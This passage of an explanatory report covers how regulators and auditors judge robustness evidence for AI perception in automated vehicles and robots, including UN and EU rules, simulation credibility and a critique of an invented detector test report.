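- **Real-world tests.** The vehicle drives in real traffic, where nobody controls the other road users.
- **In-service monitoring.** After release, the manufacturer collects and reports data on how the vehicles perform.

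The manufacturer must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are all credible. A track test can be misleading, for example, if the dummy reflects radar differently from a person.

All three kinds of test concern the whole driving system, so a pedestrian detector's score on stored pictures can support only one step of the safety case.

The rules are not yet in force everywhere that voted for them, because they belong to two treaties with different members. Under the older 1958 treaty, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the members of that treaty the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* also expected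 January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which can't be right for this regulation.

Parties to the second treaty, from 1998, include the United States, Canada and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's meetings, lists 12 parties that voted for the rules on 24 June and three that abstained. The vote did not change any country's law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, each party is expected to start adopting all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it can't.

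Manufacturers also need to know how assessors will interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance that was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due at a meeting in September.

How completely the tests must cover the operating conditions will need interpretation. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation as requiring assessors to judge the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world tests. A gap in the track tests could then be acceptable if simulation covers the missing conditions. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in presenting this requirement as central.

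Zhao and colleagues also warned that high coverage can go with weak evidence. A manufacturer could cover 100 types of encounter with one run of each and no failures, but a single run without a failure is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95% for that type. A test report should therefore give the number of runs beside any coverage figure.

### Physical tests that EU approval requires

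The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, now in force, covers driverless vehicles in fixed areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. Manufacturers can use simulation in an application for approval, but approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and can leave out only those that fall outside the vehicle's operating conditions.

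Track tests cover lane keeping, lane changes and collision avoidance, and road tests cover junctions, roundabouts and obedience to national traffic rules. In the collision tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 kilometres per hour and a cyclist dummy at 15. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, so a manufacturer can't pass both kinds of test by making the detector react to everything.

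The authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune a vehicle to a known test. The dummies must resemble real road users in the properties the sensors detect.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the perception system has "adequate robustness" against faulty sensor data and adverse environmental conditions. This requirement comes closest to testing an AI module, but it is much less specific than the collision tests. It sets no threshold and does not specify whether the evidence should come from altered recordings, simulation or real weather.

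In March 2026, the European Commission added more specific tests for valet parking. The manufacturer declares the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers then place an object of that size behind a curve, just after the top of a downward ramp, on the flat area below it, and in several other positions. Some positions are difficult because the slope of the floor changes what the car's sensors can see. The amendment left the rules on simulation unchanged.

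### When simulation counts as evidence

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to establish the credibility of the whole *toolchain*, meaning all the simulation software and models that produce the result.

1. **Define the use.** The manufacturer describes the test objective, the assumptions behind each model and the toolchain's known limitations. The assessment then sets an envelope within which the toolchain can support approval. A toolchain assessed only for dry roads would not support a claim about rain.
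2. **Check the calculations.** The manufacturer looks for programming errors, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and varies the inputs to find those that affect the result most. If a small change in tyre friction greatly changes the stopping distance, friction needs careful measurement.
3. **Compare with physical results.** The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as the detection rate, the car's speed over time or the moment it starts braking. It must justify how large a difference between simulation and reality it accepts.
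4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the models' parameters and the structure of the models, then calculates how much the result could vary. It also tries to separate random variation from uncertainty that better measurements could reduce.
5. **Keep records.** It stores every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval, and links each result to its version. Models with random elements must allow an exact rerun. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the authority.

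The fourth step can change a pass into a failure. Suppose the car must stop at least one metre short of the pedestrian. In simulation it stops 1.5 metres short, with an uncertainty of 0.6 metres either way, so the real car might stop only 0.9 metres short. To meet the requirement, the manufacturer needs a simulated gap of at least 1.6 metres.

The regulation requires strict documentation but lets manufacturers set the most important number, the maximum difference allowed between simulated and physical results, so two manufacturers could defend very different tolerances. It also allows them to validate the sensor models or the vehicle model separately, which may miss errors that occur only when the models are combined. A simulator can also meet a tolerance for the overall failure rate while predicting the wrong result for many individual tests, as with the small car and its digital twin.

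The authority can partly guard against this by running its own physical tests of the complete toolchain. It should first examine the simulations that matter most. The regulation bases the depth of the assessment on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system.

Other vehicle rules are moving in the same direction. A June 2026 amendment to the UN text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports on a workshop about wider use of simulation in vehicle approval. Most participants wanted to start from the automated-driving rules, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

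A credible simulation may still omit the AI module. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, allows simulations to assume "perfect perception" in its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*. The simulated car is given the position of every pedestrian within its sensors' range and field of view. This is reasonable for testing braking decisions, but a good result is no evidence that the car's real detector can find a pedestrian at dusk.

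### Reporting after approval

Physical tests before approval are too few to measure rare failures, so EU manufacturers must also report problems after approval. They must report critical collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. The European Commission counts a collision as critical if someone needs medical attention, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold.

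They must also submit a yearly report that gives the number of incidents per hour or kilometre and shows that the vehicles' safety performance is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. The authority can use the report to check the original simulations. If the tests predicted one emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres and the fleet averages ten over the same distance, something was missing from the tests, even if nobody has been hurt.

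### Robustness duties outside vehicle law

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system and is much less specific about testing. Owotogbe and colleagues summarise the duties. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" level, and to stay that way in use. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

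These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others. The Act also leaves type-approved vehicles largely to vehicle law, so the vehicle rules are the better starting point for carmakers.

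Providers therefore have time to decide what an "appropriate" level of robustness means for their product. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that instruments such as the AI Act set expectations without specifying how to audit robustness. The voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, doesn't specify this either.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers a general scheme for such assessments. This catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is for developers and auditors of any AI application. For robustness, it separates measures for the AI component from measures for its *embedding*, the rest of the application. It also has headings for data and for operation after release.

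For the delivery robot, evidence about the component would include the detector's results on blurred pictures. Evidence about the embedding would include tests of whether the planner slows the robot when the picture is too dark to use, and whether the bumper switch works when the detector fails. If a report covers only one of these categories, an assessor can see what kind of evidence is missing.

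### What an auditor needs

A test shows what a system did under certain conditions, while an audit assesses whether the available evidence is enough to support a stated claim. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 publications, selected from 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements for frameworks that audit robustness. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate all 43 requirements, and the practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in about 81% of the ratings.

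The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers components and suppliers outside the developer's control. For example, if another company supplies the delivery robot's detector, an update by that company could make earlier test results obsolete even if the robot's maker changes nothing.

Practitioners rated the requirements as relevant, but nobody has yet evaluated them in real audits, so we don't know whether an audit based on them would find more faults.

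The study also distinguishes three kinds of access, which limit what an auditor can conclude. With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. *White-box access* adds the model's internal values, which help the auditor search for worst-case perturbations. *Outside-the-box access* adds code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. An auditor with only black-box access to the robot's detector could measure its errors on new pictures, but couldn't check whether the developer had trained it on the test set.

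### Seven questions for a test report

A reader can use the following questions without special access. A poor answer limits what the results can support, but doesn't make the report worthless.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** It should name the thing under test, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. "The detector is robust" is too vague for any test to contradict.
2. **Which environment did the testers use?** The report should list which parts were real, including the camera, computer, brakes and surroundings.
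3. **Where did the disturbance enter?** Fog that software adds to a picture never passes through the lens, even if the picture comes from a moving robot.
4. **Was the loop closed?** An open-loop result can't support a claim about stops or collisions.
5. **What shows that the simulator is valid for this use?** The best evidence is a set of paired physical tests of the same behaviour, which the developers didn't use to adjust the simulator. The report should give the number of misses and false alarms. The same question applies to software that adds rain or fog to photographs.
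6. **How many independent trials were there?** People, places, days and machines matter more than the number of files or video frames. A report on a physical test should also state how often testers repeated each condition.
7. **Which operating conditions did nobody test?** Readers can compare the list of operating conditions with the list of tests. If a condition appears only in the first list, the report has no result for it.

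### An invented report and its conclusion

The following report is invented. It describes a test of the delivery robot's person detector:

> We evaluated the detector on 6,000 images with rain, fog, motion blur, sensor noise and low light. It found 96% of people. The robot is therefore robust in the field and can operate safely in all weather.

According to an appendix, the testers used the robot's own camera to photograph 300 different adults on three dry mornings in one town. Software then added each of the five disturbances at four levels of severity, which made 20 altered copies of every photograph. The average detection rate was between 96% and 98% for four of the disturbances and 91% for rain.

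| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Robust" and "safely" have no acceptance criterion, and the conclusion changes the subject from the detector to the robot |
| Environment | Digital, with a real camera and detector but no planner, brakes or street |
| Where the disturbance entered | In the stored file, after the camera had taken the picture |
| Loop | Open |
| Validity of the simulation | Nobody compared the computed rain and fog with real rain and fog |
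| Independent trials | At most 300 people on three mornings, not 6,000 |
| Untested conditions | Real rain, real dusk, children, wheelchair users, other towns, stopping on wet pavement |

The overall average also doesn't show the worst result. The detector found 99%, 96%, 91% and 78% of the people at the four levels of rain, from lightest to heaviest. Missing more than one person in five at the heaviest level contradicts the "all weather" claim, even without outdoor tests of the robot.

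Suppose the robot only has to work in light rain, which level 2 is meant to represent, and the detector must find at least 95% of people. The detector found 288 of 300, or 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 98%, so the true rate could be below the requirement. The interval also treats the 300 people as independent, although the testers photographed all of them in similar light, and it doesn't include any error in the computed rain.

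A conclusion that the tests support would be longer and more modest:

> The detector found 96% of 300 adults in photographs from the robot's camera after software added level 2 rain (95% confidence interval 93% to 98%), and 78% at level 4 (73% to 82%). Average detection rates for fog, blur, noise and low light were 96% to 98%. We took the photographs on three dry mornings in one town and have not compared the software's effects with real conditions. We did not test children or wheelchair users, or whether the robot stops for people.

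This version still helps the robot's developers, because it shows that they should test rain next and that the detector may fall just short of its requirement even in computed rain. The testers could start by photographing a few dozen people in real rain to find out which level of computed rain resembles it. To claim that the robot stops for people in light rain, they would need to drive the real robot towards a dummy on wet pavement.
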